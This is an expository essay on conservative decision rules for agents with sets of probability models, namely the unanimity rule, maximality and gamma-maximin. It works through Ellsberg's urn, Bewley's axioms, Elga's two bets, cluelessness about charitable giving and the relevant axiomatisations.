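# Conservative Decision Rules under Model Uncertainty and Their Cost in Expressiveness

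## Sets of probability models and what counts as a conservative rule

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results of her options depend on facts she does not know. On the standard account, Bayesianism, she has a single probability function and should choose the option with the highest expected utility. This requires very precise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of global mean surface temperature rising by more than four degrees by 2080. Perhaps the right probability is 0.75, but it is hard to see why 0.75001 would be wrong.

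An agent who cannot settle on one probability function can keep a set of all those she finds plausible. She then needs a way to choose, or to decide what to assert, when the members of the set disagree. Conservative rules let her rely only on what holds across the whole set. Her conclusions then do not depend on an arbitrary pick from the set, but she may be able to conclude much less.

### From one model to a credal set

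A model, in what follows, is one probability function over the possible states of the world. An option f pays some amount f(s) in each state s. The expected utility of f on a model p is the average of those payoffs, weighted by the probabilities:

Eₚ(f) = Σ p(s) × f(s), summing over all states s.

The payoffs are in units of utility, so a payoff of 2 is worth twice a payoff of 1, and attitudes to risk need no separate treatment. If a coin has a 0.5 chance of heads, a bet that pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected utility of 0.5. An agent with one probability model can compare any two options because each has a single expected utility under that model.

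An agent's credal set, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi, is the set of all the models she treats as plausible. Economists call it a set of priors, as does Hill (2018) in *Decision under Uncertainty*, a survey of work by economists and philosophers. One can picture the set as a committee in which each member is completely confident in one model. The agent's state of opinion is that of the whole committee, including its disagreements.

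The lower probability of a proposition X is the smallest probability that any model in the set assigns it, and the upper probability is the largest. (Strictly, they are the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound, since the values may approach a limit without reaching it.) Each model's probabilities for X and not-X sum to 1, so the upper probability of X equals 1 minus the lower probability of not-X. The lower expectation of an option is the smallest expected utility that any model assigns it; statisticians also call this its lower prevision. A bet that pays 1 if X is true and 0 otherwise has expected utility p(X) under each model p, so its lower expectation is the lower probability of X.

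### Reasons for keeping a set

The best-known reason is a pattern of choices that the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. One marble is drawn, and a bet on its colour wins a prize if it is correct. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

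No single model fits both preferences. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, blue and yellow, preferring red to blue requires r > b, while preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. Yellow adds the same amount to both sides, so a Bayesian holds that it should make no difference to the preference. Decision theorists call this requirement the sure-thing principle.

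A credal set makes sense of these choices. Every model in the set gives red probability 1/3, while blue can have any probability from 0 to 2/3 and yellow has the rest. The bet on red is therefore worth 1/3 under every model, while the bet on blue is worth anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The bet on "blue or yellow" is worth 2/3 under every model, while the bet on "red or yellow" is worth anywhere from 1/3 to 1. In both pairs, people take the bet whose value does not depend on the model.

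The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this pattern of choices robust across many experimental subjects, but also cites experiments in which it is rarer than people had thought. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people suspect whoever offers the bet has some advantage over them, a suspicion that a single model can accommodate. Hill adds that with ten possible colours rather than two, people tend to prefer the unknown urn. Dislike of unknown probabilities is therefore common but far from universal. The case for credal sets requires the choices to be reasonable, not universal. Ellsberg (1961) insisted in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that the behaviour was "deliberate and orderly" rather than a slip, whereas a strict Bayesian has to call it irrational.

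Ellsberg's choices also bear on what a credal set represents. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes an agent who has a determinate probability but can report it only roughly from one whose judgement is itself indeterminate. Katie Steele argues that Ellsberg's choices call for real indeterminacy, because if one exact model lay behind a rough report, the choices would maximise expected utility on that model, and there is no such model. Indeterminacy need not reflect confusion. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes, Levi says that declining to name a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one.

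A different argument starts from belief rather than choice. Suppose an agent knows that one coin is fair and has seen about half of a hundred tosses land heads. She knows nothing about the bias of a second coin and has never seen it tossed. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of evidence, which is how far it favours one outcome over another, from its weight, which is how much evidence there is. The balance is even for both coins, but the weight is much greater for the first. A single model will typically give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, whereas a credal set can give exactly 0.5 for the fair coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the other.

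Bayesians can reasonably reply that the difference shows up in how the two probabilities respond to new evidence. Suppose a Bayesian starts by treating every possible bias of the second coin as equally likely. One toss landing heads moves her probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. If she had already seen fifty heads in a hundred tosses, another head would have moved it only from 0.5 to about 0.505. So the conditional probabilities in her single model reflect the weight of her evidence. But that weight doesn't affect her choice between bets on the next toss, since both bets have an expected utility of 0.5. Hill concludes that the complaint about belief and the complaint about choice are strongest together, which seems right, since the complaint about belief is fairly weak on its own.

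The width of an interval also doesn't measure the weight of evidence. An agent with plenty of evidence may still have a wide interval, for example when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased.

The least contentious reason for a set involves no ignorance about single events at all. Say an agent gives rain in Leeds tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and rain in York 0.7, and has no information about how the two are related. Rain in both cities cannot be more probable than rain in Leeds, so its probability is at most 0.6. It is at least 0.3, because 0.6 and 0.7 add up to 1.3 and the two events have to overlap by the excess over 1. In general,

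max{0, p(X) + p(Y) − 1} ≤ p(X and Y) ≤ min{p(X), p(Y)}.

By similar reasoning, the probability of rain in at least one of the cities lies between 0.7 and 1. Any exact number would require an assumption beyond what she knows. For example, treating the events as independent would give a probability of exactly 0.42 for rain in both, but independence is a bad assumption for two cities this close.

### One coin and three options

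Conservative rules are easiest to compare with a small example. A coin's chance of heads, h, lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, and the agent's credal set contains one model for each value in that range. She has three options.

| Option | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected utility on the model with chance h | Range across the credal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | h | 0.4 to 0.7 |
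| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | exactly 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 − h | 0.3 to 0.6 |

The lower expectations are 0.4 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.3 for C.

The ranges do not show how the values of A and C are related. The two values add up to 1 on every model, so the model that puts A at 0.7 puts C at 0.3. Someone who saw only the ranges might think that A could be worth 0.4 while C was worth 0.3, but no model in the set gives both values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects identifying a belief with an interval, because the interval only summarizes the set of models that constitutes the belief.

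The lower probabilities of heads and tails, 0.4 and 0.3, add up to 0.7. If a lower probability is the degree to which the evidence supports a proposition, the remaining 0.3 is the degree to which the evidence supports neither heads nor tails. For an agent with one model, this remainder is zero for every proposition, however little she knows.

Taking a weighted average of the models produces another single model, so an agent who chooses by it, like any other Bayesian, cannot make Ellsberg's choices. For example, equal weights across the range give a chance of heads of 0.55, which makes A worth 0.55 and B and C worth 0.45 each. If the agent has good grounds for the weights, she should probably use them rather than the credal set, which is for agents who lack such grounds.

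### What makes a rule conservative

A rule is conservative here if each of its verdicts rests on something that is true under every model in the credal set. The unanimity rule ranks one option above another only if its expected value is higher under every model. Gamma-maximin, which economists call maxmin expected utility, evaluates each option separately by its lower expectation, which is its expected value under the least favourable model, and chooses the option for which this is highest. The chosen option's expected value is at least that high whichever model in the set is right.

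The two rules give different results on Ellsberg's urn. Gamma-maximin ranks the bet on red (1/3) above the bet on blue (0), and "blue or yellow" (2/3) above "red or yellow" (1/3), as many people do. The unanimity rule ranks neither pair, because blue is the better bet if all sixty of the other marbles are blue, and red is better if none are. In Hill's terms, the unanimity rule keeps the sure-thing principle but gives up the requirement that an agent can rank any two options, while gamma-maximin keeps that requirement and gives up the sure-thing principle. Gamma-maximin can also prefer a bet that some models rank lower. On the model with sixty blue marbles, the bet on blue is worth twice as much as the bet on red that the rule prefers.

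Gamma-maximin, which uses only the least favourable model, is also more cautious than the people who inspired it. Ellsberg described them as acting conservatively "without actually expecting the worst" and behaving as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest.

Some rules for credal sets are not conservative. The Hurwicz criterion takes a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest expected utility, and with equal weights it values the bet on blue at 1/3, the same as the bet on red. It is conservative only when all the weight is on the lowest value, which makes it gamma-maximin. E-admissibility is not conservative either, because it permits any option that has the highest expected utility on at least one model.

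The requirement that every model support a choice can also apply to assertions. An agent might accept a proposition only if every model gives it at least some threshold probability, that is, if its lower probability reaches the threshold.

### Two senses of expressive power

The expressive power of a way of representing belief is the range of differences between belief states that it can record. Campbell-Moore and Konek (2019) use the phrase this way in *Believing Probabilistic Contents*, where they rank formal frameworks by generality. Lower and upper probabilities rank near the bottom because they lose some judgements of the form "X is at least as likely as Y" that a set of models keeps. The expressive power of a decision rule, by contrast, is the range of comparisons and assertions it lets the agent make.

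As a representation, a credal set is clearly more expressive than a single model. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being undecided between them, and a small improvement to one option shows the difference. Suppose a coin has a wholly unknown bias, and one bet pays 1 on heads while another pays 1 on tails. An agent whose only model puts heads at 0.5 is indifferent, so raising the prize for heads to 1.01 makes her prefer the heads bet. An agent whose credal set contains every chance from 0 to 1 has models that disagree about which bet is better, both before and after the change. An agent with a credal set can also decline both sides of a bet. With a single model, if one side has an expected utility of e, the other has −e, so at least one of them is always acceptable.

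A conservative rule, however, has to work with those same disagreements. The unanimity rule may give neither a ranking nor a tie where the single-model agent has one or the other. In the example of the coin with a chance between 0.4 and 0.7, it ranks none of the three options above another. Gamma-maximin always gives a ranking, but it values A the same as a certain payment of 0.4, even though A is worth more than that on every model except one. Adding models to the set lets the agent record more ignorance, but it can only remove rankings from the unanimity rule, and it can only lower the values gamma-maximin uses or leave them unchanged.

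Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, rejects the assumption that a decision theory must classify every act as either permissible or impermissible. An act is determinately permissible if every function in the set permits it. If only some of them permit it, Rinard calls its permissibility indeterminate.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) draws the opposite lesson, arguing from a sequence of bets that perfectly rational agents always have perfectly sharp probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that even if no good decision rule for credal sets existed, that would not make them a bad model of belief. This is logically correct, but a single model can already record the weight of evidence to some extent, and much of the case for credal sets was that they let this weight affect choice. Someone who adopts them for that reason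 does need a good decision rule.

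## Preferring an option only when every model agrees

The best-known defence of the unanimity rule is Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), which had circulated since 1986. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not.

Bewley starts from a puzzle about betting. If two Bayesians have the same aims, options and information but would choose differently, they must have different probabilities, so they should be willing to bet against each other. Yet people constantly disagree about decisions and rarely bet on them outside casinos and racetracks. The unanimity rule explains this, because two agents who follow it will bet on an event only if one's lowest probability for it is above the other's highest. If one puts the chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.7 and the other between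 0.3 and 0.6, they disagree, but no bet on heads is acceptable to both.

### The axioms

Bewley takes a standard set of axioms for expected utility and removes completeness, which requires that the agent can rank any two options or else finds them equally good. He keeps transitivity, a technical continuity condition, and the requirement that more utility in some state and no less in any other is an improvement. He also keeps independence. For any options f, g and h, and any probability t strictly between 0 and 1, the agent prefers f to g exactly when

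t·f + (1 − t)·h ≻ t·g + (1 − t)·h,

where ≻ means "is preferred to" and the left-hand side is a lottery that gives f with probability t and h otherwise. Both lotteries have the same chance of h, so h should make no difference to the preference. The sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's choices violate, rests on the same idea.

Bewley proves that preferences satisfying these axioms always come from a credal set, so he doesn't need to assume one. Independence implies that a preference for f over g depends only on the difference f − g, state by state, so all the agent's preferences can be described by listing the gambles she prefers to nothing. If two gambles are on the list, so are their sum and every positive multiple of either. The list therefore forms a convex cone, and by a standard theorem of geometry, there is a set of probability functions such that a gamble is on the list exactly when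 its expected value is positive under every function in the set. Adding completeness, the one axiom Bewley drops, would widen the cone to half of the whole space, and only one probability function would fit.

### What to do when the models disagree

The axioms don't determine what the agent chooses when her models rank the options differently. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the agent has a status quo and leaves it only for an option she prefers.

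In the earlier coin example, the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7, A pays 1 on heads, and B pays a sure 0.45. If the agent holds B and is offered A in exchange, she declines, because A is worth less than 0.45 on some models. She would want more than 0.05 on top of A, which would make the exchange worthwhile even if the chance of heads is 0.4. If she starts with A, she will want more than 0.25 on top of B to give it up. Two agents with the same credal set and the same tastes can therefore hold different options and have no reason to trade. Bewley suggests that this could explain why many kinds of insurance have no market, and perhaps why wage contracts are long and rigid.

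Bewley argues only that inertia is consistent with rationality, not that it follows from it. Even consistency is hard to show, because an agent who planned her whole life in advance would have no obvious status quo. In one version, inertia applies only to opportunities that come as a complete surprise, and the status quo is what she had already planned. In another, she foresees the opportunities, but they are recognisably new and independent of everything else she does. Bewley proves that in this case some plan satisfies inertia and no other plan is better on every model. The loosest version covers anything she had not planned for.

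Bewley gives an example in which ignoring an unlikely opportunity does harm. A woman will later earn either 3 or 5, can borrow against that income now, and puts the probability of the low income between 1/6 and 1/3. If she ignores the possibility of being offered insurance, borrowing 2 is a reasonable plan. When the offer comes, her models disagree about whether to accept it, so under inertia she declines. Had she allowed for the offer from the start, however small its probability, she could have done better on every model by borrowing slightly more and planning to buy a little insurance. Bewley still defends inertia on the grounds that nobody can plan for everything and that sticking to plans makes life simpler. This makes inertia a sensible habit, but it's a weaker defence than the one he gives for the other versions.

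Maximality makes no use of a status quo. It permits an option if no single alternative has a higher expected utility on every model. It permits all three options in the example:

- A is better than B if the chance of heads is above 0.45, and worse if it is below.
- A is better than C if the chance is above 0.5, and worse if it is below.
- C is better than B if the chance is below 0.55, and worse if it is above.

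Suppose the agent can also choose C, a sure 0.46. Maximality now rules out B, because C is better than B on every model, but it still permits A and C. So adding a third option can rule out just one of two options that were both permissible before.

Permitting B is odd even without the new option. On every model, either A or C is worth at least 0.5, so B is never the best choice, and E-admissibility would rule it out. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) puts this first among the rule's faults. He still finds maximality at least as plausible as its rivals, partly because it does not impose a preference where the models disagree.

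### Preferences an agent can prove

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) interpret the unanimity rule in terms of argument. They call a choice objectively rational if the agent can convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that she is wrong. They suggest thinking of "being able to convince" as having a proof, which may start from statistical evidence and accepted scientific facts and use logic, mathematics and the axioms of decision theory.

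On this reading, some axioms work as rules of inference. If the agent can prove that f is at least as good as g, and that g is at least as good as h, transitivity lets her combine these into a proof that f is at least as good as h. Independence lets her extend a proof about f and g to lotteries that mix each of them with h. Completeness, by contrast, would require a proof in one direction or the other for every pair of options, and there is no reason to expect that when evidence is limited.

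Their first theorem makes the connection exact. Let f ≿ g mean that f is provably at least as good as g. The theorem assumes that ≿ is transitive, that every option is at least as good as itself, and that f ≿ g whenever f has at least as good a result in every state. It also assumes continuity, independence, at least one strict preference, and completeness for options whose results do not depend on the state. (This last condition means that any gaps come from uncertainty about the world and not from uncertainty about what the agent wants.) These conditions hold if and only if there are a non-empty, closed and convex set C of models and a non-constant utility function u such that, for all f and g,

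f ≿ g if and only if Eₚ[u(f)] ≥ Eₚ[u(g)] for every p in C.

A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Only one set C fits a given agent, and u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The theorem uses "at least as high" where Bewley uses "higher", which matters when two options tie on some model. For example, A is worth exactly 0.4 if the chance of heads is 0.4, and more on every other model. Gilboa and colleagues' agent can prove that A is better than a sure 0.4, while Bewley's agent has no preference between them.

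Under the unanimity rule, an agent can assert that f is at least as good as g exactly when this is true on every model. If it is true on some models and false on others, as with A and B, she can assert neither that f is at least as good as g nor that g is better.

Since C is unique, the full list of what she can prove still determines this closed and convex set. The list omits only differences that disappear on averaging. For example, an agent who thinks the chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.7 can prove the same things about bets on one toss as an agent who also allows every value in between.

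The word "objective" is slightly too strong here. Gilboa and colleagues say that "intersubjective" would be more precise, and that what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective, like the choice of a significance level in statistics. A proof convinces only people who accept its premises. The agent also has to choose when she can prove nothing, and the paper then completes her preferences with a worst-case rule.

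### Having no preference and being indifferent

A small improvement can also distinguish indecision from indifference outside betting. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, imagine someone who can save her mother from a flood or her father from an avalanche, but not both. She has no preference. Then she remembers that the government gives free grief counselling to the relatives of flood victims, which makes saving her father slightly better than it would be without the counselling. If the two rescues had been exactly equal in value, she would now be rationally required to save her father. Bales and colleagues find that implausible and conclude that the rescues were not equal in value.

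A credal set determines how much A must improve to be preferred to B. Adding 0.01 or 0.04 to A leaves the two incomparable, but adding more than 0.05 makes A better on every model. Under the unanimity rule, an agent is indifferent between two options only if they have equal expected utility on every model. For example, a ticket that pays 0.9 if a fair coin lands heads is worth 0.45, the same as B, whatever the other coin's bias. The agent is therefore indifferent between the ticket and B, and any improvement to one makes it preferred to the other.

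Economists have often doubted that the distinction between incomparability and indifference matters in practice. Bewley grants that if choice defines preference, no options are incomparable, because someone who picks one either will or will not take a small bribe to switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that incomparability does affect behaviour, because a small improvement to one option need not settle the choice. That seems right for a pattern of choices, though not for any single one. A sceptic could still describe the pattern as intransitive indifference, but not as an ordinary complete ranking.

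The same pattern leaves the agent open to exploitation, as Bales and colleagues note. Suppose she holds A and swaps it for B. She then pays 0.01 to exchange B for a sure 0.47, which is an improvement according to every model, and swaps the 0.47 for A. Maximality permits each step individually, yet she holds A again and is 0.01 poorer. This is a money pump, since someone could repeat the cycle indefinitely. Inertia blocks it at the first step because she does not prefer B to A.

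### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument for sharp probabilities uses a case in which the agent takes too few trades rather than too many. She knows that she is about to get two offers, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The tails bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. The heads bet wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If h is the chance of heads, and h can be anything from 0 to 1, her possible plans have these values:

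| Plan | Expected utility | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | exactly 0 |
| Accept only the tails bet | 15 − 25h | −10 to 15 |
| Accept only the heads bet | 25h − 10 | −10 to 15 |
| Accept both | 5 | exactly 5 |

An agent with a single model never refuses both bets. The tails bet has positive expected utility when h is below 0.6, and the heads bet does when h is above 0.4, so at least one is always better than refusing. With the full credal set, each bet taken alone is incomparable with refusing it. Maximality, applied to one offer at a time, therefore lets the agent refuse both bets, even though taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga argued that no decision rule for credal sets could properly forbid this.

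According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandler, and also Sahlin and Weirich, pointed out that some rules do forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Mogensen shows how gamma-maximin forbids it if the agent reasons backwards from the second offer. If she has accepted the tails bet, accepting the heads bet guarantees 5 while refusing it risks an expected loss of 10, so she'll accept. If she has refused the tails bet, accepting the heads bet risks the same loss while refusing it guarantees 0, so she'll refuse. Accepting the tails bet therefore leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so she accepts it.

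Bradley and Steele defend the more permissive rules, arguing that a rule may legitimately permit refusing both bets and that the rule forbidding this has strange consequences elsewhere. For example, Gamma-maximin can require an agent to pay to avoid free information. They also argue that Elga's reasoning would prove too much, because a parallel argument would show that no two goods are ever incommensurable. Moss compares the agent's position to a moral dilemma to explain why people have conflicting intuitions about it. She also offers her own decision theory, although Bradley has argued that it has difficulty with a version of Ellsberg's choices.

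Bewley's theory, published before Elga's paper, already contains another answer. He applies maximality to whole plans, and refusing both bets is worse than accepting both on every model, so an agent who foresees both offers must accept at least one. If she has refused the tails bet, she has to take the heads bet, even though someone with the same credal set who was offered only the heads bet could turn it down. Mogensen points out that this means giving up the principle that a sequence of choices is rational whenever each choice in it is. Giving it up seems acceptable here, since she knew about both bets when she refused the first. But applying maximality to plans doesn't help if the offers come as surprises. Under inertia she then refuses each one and loses the sure 5 that an agent with a single model would often have secured.

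### Cluelessness about the long run

Mogensen's example is a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500. A donor who wants to do as much good as possible would seem to have a clear reason to choose the Against Malaria Foundation.

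Mogensen argues that she may not. Most of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-run effects, about which the evidence conflicts. Saving children may increase the population, but it may also lead parents to have fewer children, and studies disagree about how much this offsets the lives saved. A larger population could strain the environment or speed up invention. Even a tiny change in the risk of human extinction could outweigh all the direct benefits. The donor's credal set should therefore include some model on which the wishes do more good, so maximality permits either donation. Mogensen expects the same result for the other charities GiveWell recommends.

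Ordinary ignorance of the future would not be enough for this. *The Cluelessness Objection*, an essay on a website about utilitarianism, describes a distinction drawn by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Saving a stranger might, through a chain of accidents, cause or prevent a genocide thousands of years from now. The agent has no reason to think either more likely, so she can give them equal probability and ignore both. But in what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are systematic reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them, so giving the possibilities equal probability seems arbitrary.

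The weakest step in Mogensen's argument is the claim about the donor's credal set. He admits that he cannot prove a rational agent's models must be so spread out, and relies on the intuition that they should be. He concludes only that nobody can rule out maximality, and that one should therefore avoid conclusions that conflict with it.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose that the agent set aside the effects she is clueless about. In a version of their example, the future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they do not. The probability of running out is 0.3 if she funds a wish, and anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 if she funds bed nets. (Kollin and colleagues start that range at 0.3, but then the nets are not better for the future on any model, and by their own definition the agent would not be clueless about it.)

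| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | The future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 10 | 0 | −70 to 20 | −60 to 30 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The nets have the higher total if the probability of running out when using them is below 0.36, and the lower total if it is above 0.36. The unanimity rule therefore doesn't rank the two options. If the agent ignores the future, the nets have a total of 10 and the other option has a total of 1.

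It is hard to specify what to leave out. One version, bottom-up bracketing, drops each beneficiary for whom the models disagree. Kollin and colleagues show that this can lead an agent to choose a much worse option. Suppose one option gives 1 to Ann for certain, and gives 10 to either Bob or Carol depending on an event whose probability is completely unknown. The alternative gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Carol would have received nothing under the first option. The models disagree about which option is better for Bob, and likewise for Carol, so the agent drops them both and considers only Ann. The agent therefore chooses the first option, which gives a total of 11, although the alternative would have given 20 for certain. Elga's case has the same structure, because it combines two individually ambiguous bets into an unambiguous pair.

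Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which the models agree. Here the largest group is all three people, so the agent takes the 20. In the charity case it is the two children, so she buys bed nets. Bracketing keeps every ranking that unanimity gives and adds others.

Both versions can produce cycles, in which the agent ranks one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Kollin and colleagues respond by applying bracketing to sequences of choices in a way that keeps her from being exploited as a money pump. A more basic worry is that the verdict depends on how one divides up the beneficiaries. Kollin and colleagues allow the units to be people, episodes in people's lives or regions of space and time. If the child at risk of malaria and the future belong to a single unit, say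 one region through all of history, the models disagree about that unit and bracketing sets it aside. Only the child with a wish remains, so bracketing recommends the wish. The proposal therefore recovers the common-sense answer only with a suitable division, and the agent needs a reason for choosing that division other than the answer it gives.

### Asking for less than unanimity

Other economists have weakened the demand for agreement directly. In *Unanimity of two selves in decision making*, Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024) rank one option above another if both its lowest and its highest expected utilities are higher. In the coin example, this puts A (0.4 to 0.7) above C (0.3 to 0.6) but leaves B incomparable with both. The rule ranks A above C even though C is worth 0.6 and A only 0.4 under one of the models, because it doesn't compare the options model by model. Bardier and colleagues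 contrast it with a much stricter rule by Echenique and others, which requires the lowest value of one option to exceed the highest value of the other. The stricter rule cannot even rank A above a version of A that pays 0.1 less whatever happens.

One can also let some models count for less. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) uses Faro's generalisation of Bewley's preferences, which gives each model a tolerance. One option still counts as at least as good as another if, on each model, it falls short by no more than that model's tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 when the chance of heads is 0.4, shrinks steadily to zero at 0.5, and is zero above that. Then A is at least as good as a sure 0.5, and a sure 0.5 is at least as good as C. But A is not at least as good as C, because the two shortfalls add up to 0.2 when the chance is 0.4,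 which exceeds the tolerance. The paper notes that these preferences are transitive only when they reduce to Bewley's.

Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, explain why an agent who wants to compare more options has to accept easier tests of agreement among models, which make inconsistent rankings more likely. Lehrer and Teper's rule, the opposite extreme from Bewley's, counts f as at least as good as g if even one model supports that ranking. It can compare any two options, but it treats them as tied when the models disagree. It ranks A equal to both a sure 0.45 and a sure 0.46, so it is not transitive. Nakamura and Yanagita study preferences between these extremes, in which the agent has several sets of models and accepts a ranking if every model in at least one set agrees. They show that completeness corresponds to accepting a ranking if it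 passes either this test or a second one, in which every set must contain at least one model that agrees. A weak form of transitivity corresponds to requiring both tests.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Unanimity can also be misleading when it does occur. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called agreement spurious if people reach the same verdict for conflicting reasons. Suppose Ann and Bob are considering a joint project. Ann thinks rain has a probability of 0.9, and she will gain 1 if it rains and lose 2 if it doesn't. Bob thinks rain has a probability of 0.1, and he will lose 2 if it rains and gain 1 if it doesn't. Each has an expected gain of 0.7, so both favour the project. But Bob has an expected loss of 1.7 on Ann's forecast, and Ann has the same expected loss on Bob's. Whichever forecast is right, the project does more harm than good. Mongin concluded that society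 has little reason to act on unanimous preferences of this kind.

A single agent with a credal set has only one utility function, so her case is less worrying. Suppose she thinks a coin's chance of heads is either 0.1 or 0.9, and can choose between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if two tosses land the same way. The bet is worth 0.82 on both models, because two tails are likely on the first and two heads are likely on the second. Although these reasons conflict, the bet is better if either model is right, by an ordinary proof by cases. Averaging the two models doesn't change the bet's value.

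The agreement depends on the credal set containing no models between these two. If the coin is fair, the bet is worth 0.5 and the sure 0.6 is better. Suppose the figures 0.1 and 0.9 came from two experts, and the agent suspects that each has exaggerated in a different direction. She should then add the fair coin to her credal set, and the models no longer all agree. Requiring the set to be convex would not have added the fair coin, because under an average of the two original models the first toss is strong evidence about the second, whereas tosses of a coin known to be fair are independent.

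## Choosing by the lowest expected utility

An agent often has to choose even when the unanimity rule ranks none of her options. Gamma-maximin ranks them all by their lower expectations. In the coin example these are 0.4 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.3 for C, so she picks B, even though B is not the best option on any of her models.

### Lowest expectations and worst outcomes

Gamma-maximin is easy to confuse with maximin, an older rule by the statistician Abraham Wald that compares the worst outcomes of the options and uses no probabilities. A and C each pay nothing in one of the two states, while B always pays 0.45, so Wald's rule also picks B. If B paid only 0.35, Gamma-maximin would pick A, which has an expected utility of at least 0.4 on every model, but Wald's rule would still pick B, even if B paid 0.01. The two rules coincide if the credal set contains every possible probability function,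 because for each state it then includes a model that gives that state probability 1. If the set contains only one model, Gamma-maximin is the same as maximizing expected utility.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses an example by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Wald's rule picks the second option, which seems sensible if nothing is known about the probabilities. But it would still pick the second if the first were 99.99999% likely to give $100 and the second 99.99999% likely to give the slap, even though the first might well be better in that case. Gamma-maximin can use this kind of information about probabilities.

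John Rawls thought Wald's rule suited only situations in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the rule guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst results of the other options. Only the first condition is about uncertainty. The other two are about how much the outcomes matter to the chooser, which payoffs in units of utility already take into account.

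Gamma-maximin is also less cautious than it sounds. *Knightian uncertainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a game with two boxes. The agent faces one box, has no idea which, and must open either its top or its bottom drawer. We treat dollars as utility.

| Drawer | In box 1 | In box 2 | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1% chance of winning $99,300, otherwise lose $1,000 (expected gain $3) | 1% chance of winning $99,500, otherwise lose $1,000 (expected gain $5) | $3 |
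| Bottom | $2 for certain | $10 for certain | $2 |

Gamma-maximin selects the top drawer, which loses $1,000 with a probability of 99%. Wald's rule selects the bottom drawer, as would a Bayesian who gave box 2 a probability above 1/6. The essay concludes that Gamma-maximin is too cautious about one kind of uncertainty and no more cautious than any Bayesian about the rest.

The essay's remedy is to put caution into the utilities, so that a painful loss counts for more than its dollar value. This works for the drawers, but it can't explain Ellsberg's choices. All four of his bets have the same two outcomes, winning the prize or not, so changing the utility of the prize doesn't affect how a Bayesian ranks them.

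### The axioms

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, journal version 1989) gives axioms for the rule. The axioms keep completeness, transitivity, continuity, and the principle that an option at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. The main changes are to independence, which says that mixing two options with the same third option should not change how the agent ranks them.

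Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is constant, meaning it has the same result in every state. They call this condition certainty-independence. A constant option adds the same amount on every model, so the model that was worst for f is still worst after mixing. Under their other distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, an agent who is indifferent between f and g considers any mixture of the two at least as good as either.

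Gilboa and colleagues use an example to explain why full independence is too strong. There are two states, and the agent knows nothing about which is more likely. Option f yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, written (1, 0), and g yields (0, 1). She has to choose, and by symmetry she may decide that they are equally good. Now mix each of them half and half with f. Mixing f with itself still gives (1, 0), but mixing g with f gives (0.5, 0.5), a complete hedge. Full independence requires her to be indifferent between these mixtures too. She could reasonably object that the first is uncertain and the second is not. If her credal set contains every probability for the first state, f and g each have a lower expectation of 0, while the hedge has a lower expectation of 0.5.

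The same thing happens with the coin. Gamma-maximin ranks A above C, by 0.4 to 0.3. But an equal mixture of C and A is worth 0.5 on every model, so it ranks above both B and A mixed with itself, which is still worth 0.4. If the agent can toss a fair coin to decide between A and C, she should do that instead of taking B. But she has to be bound by the result, because once the coin has landed she holds either A or C, and under Gamma-maximin she would swap either one for B. Owning half of A and half of C would avoid the problem.

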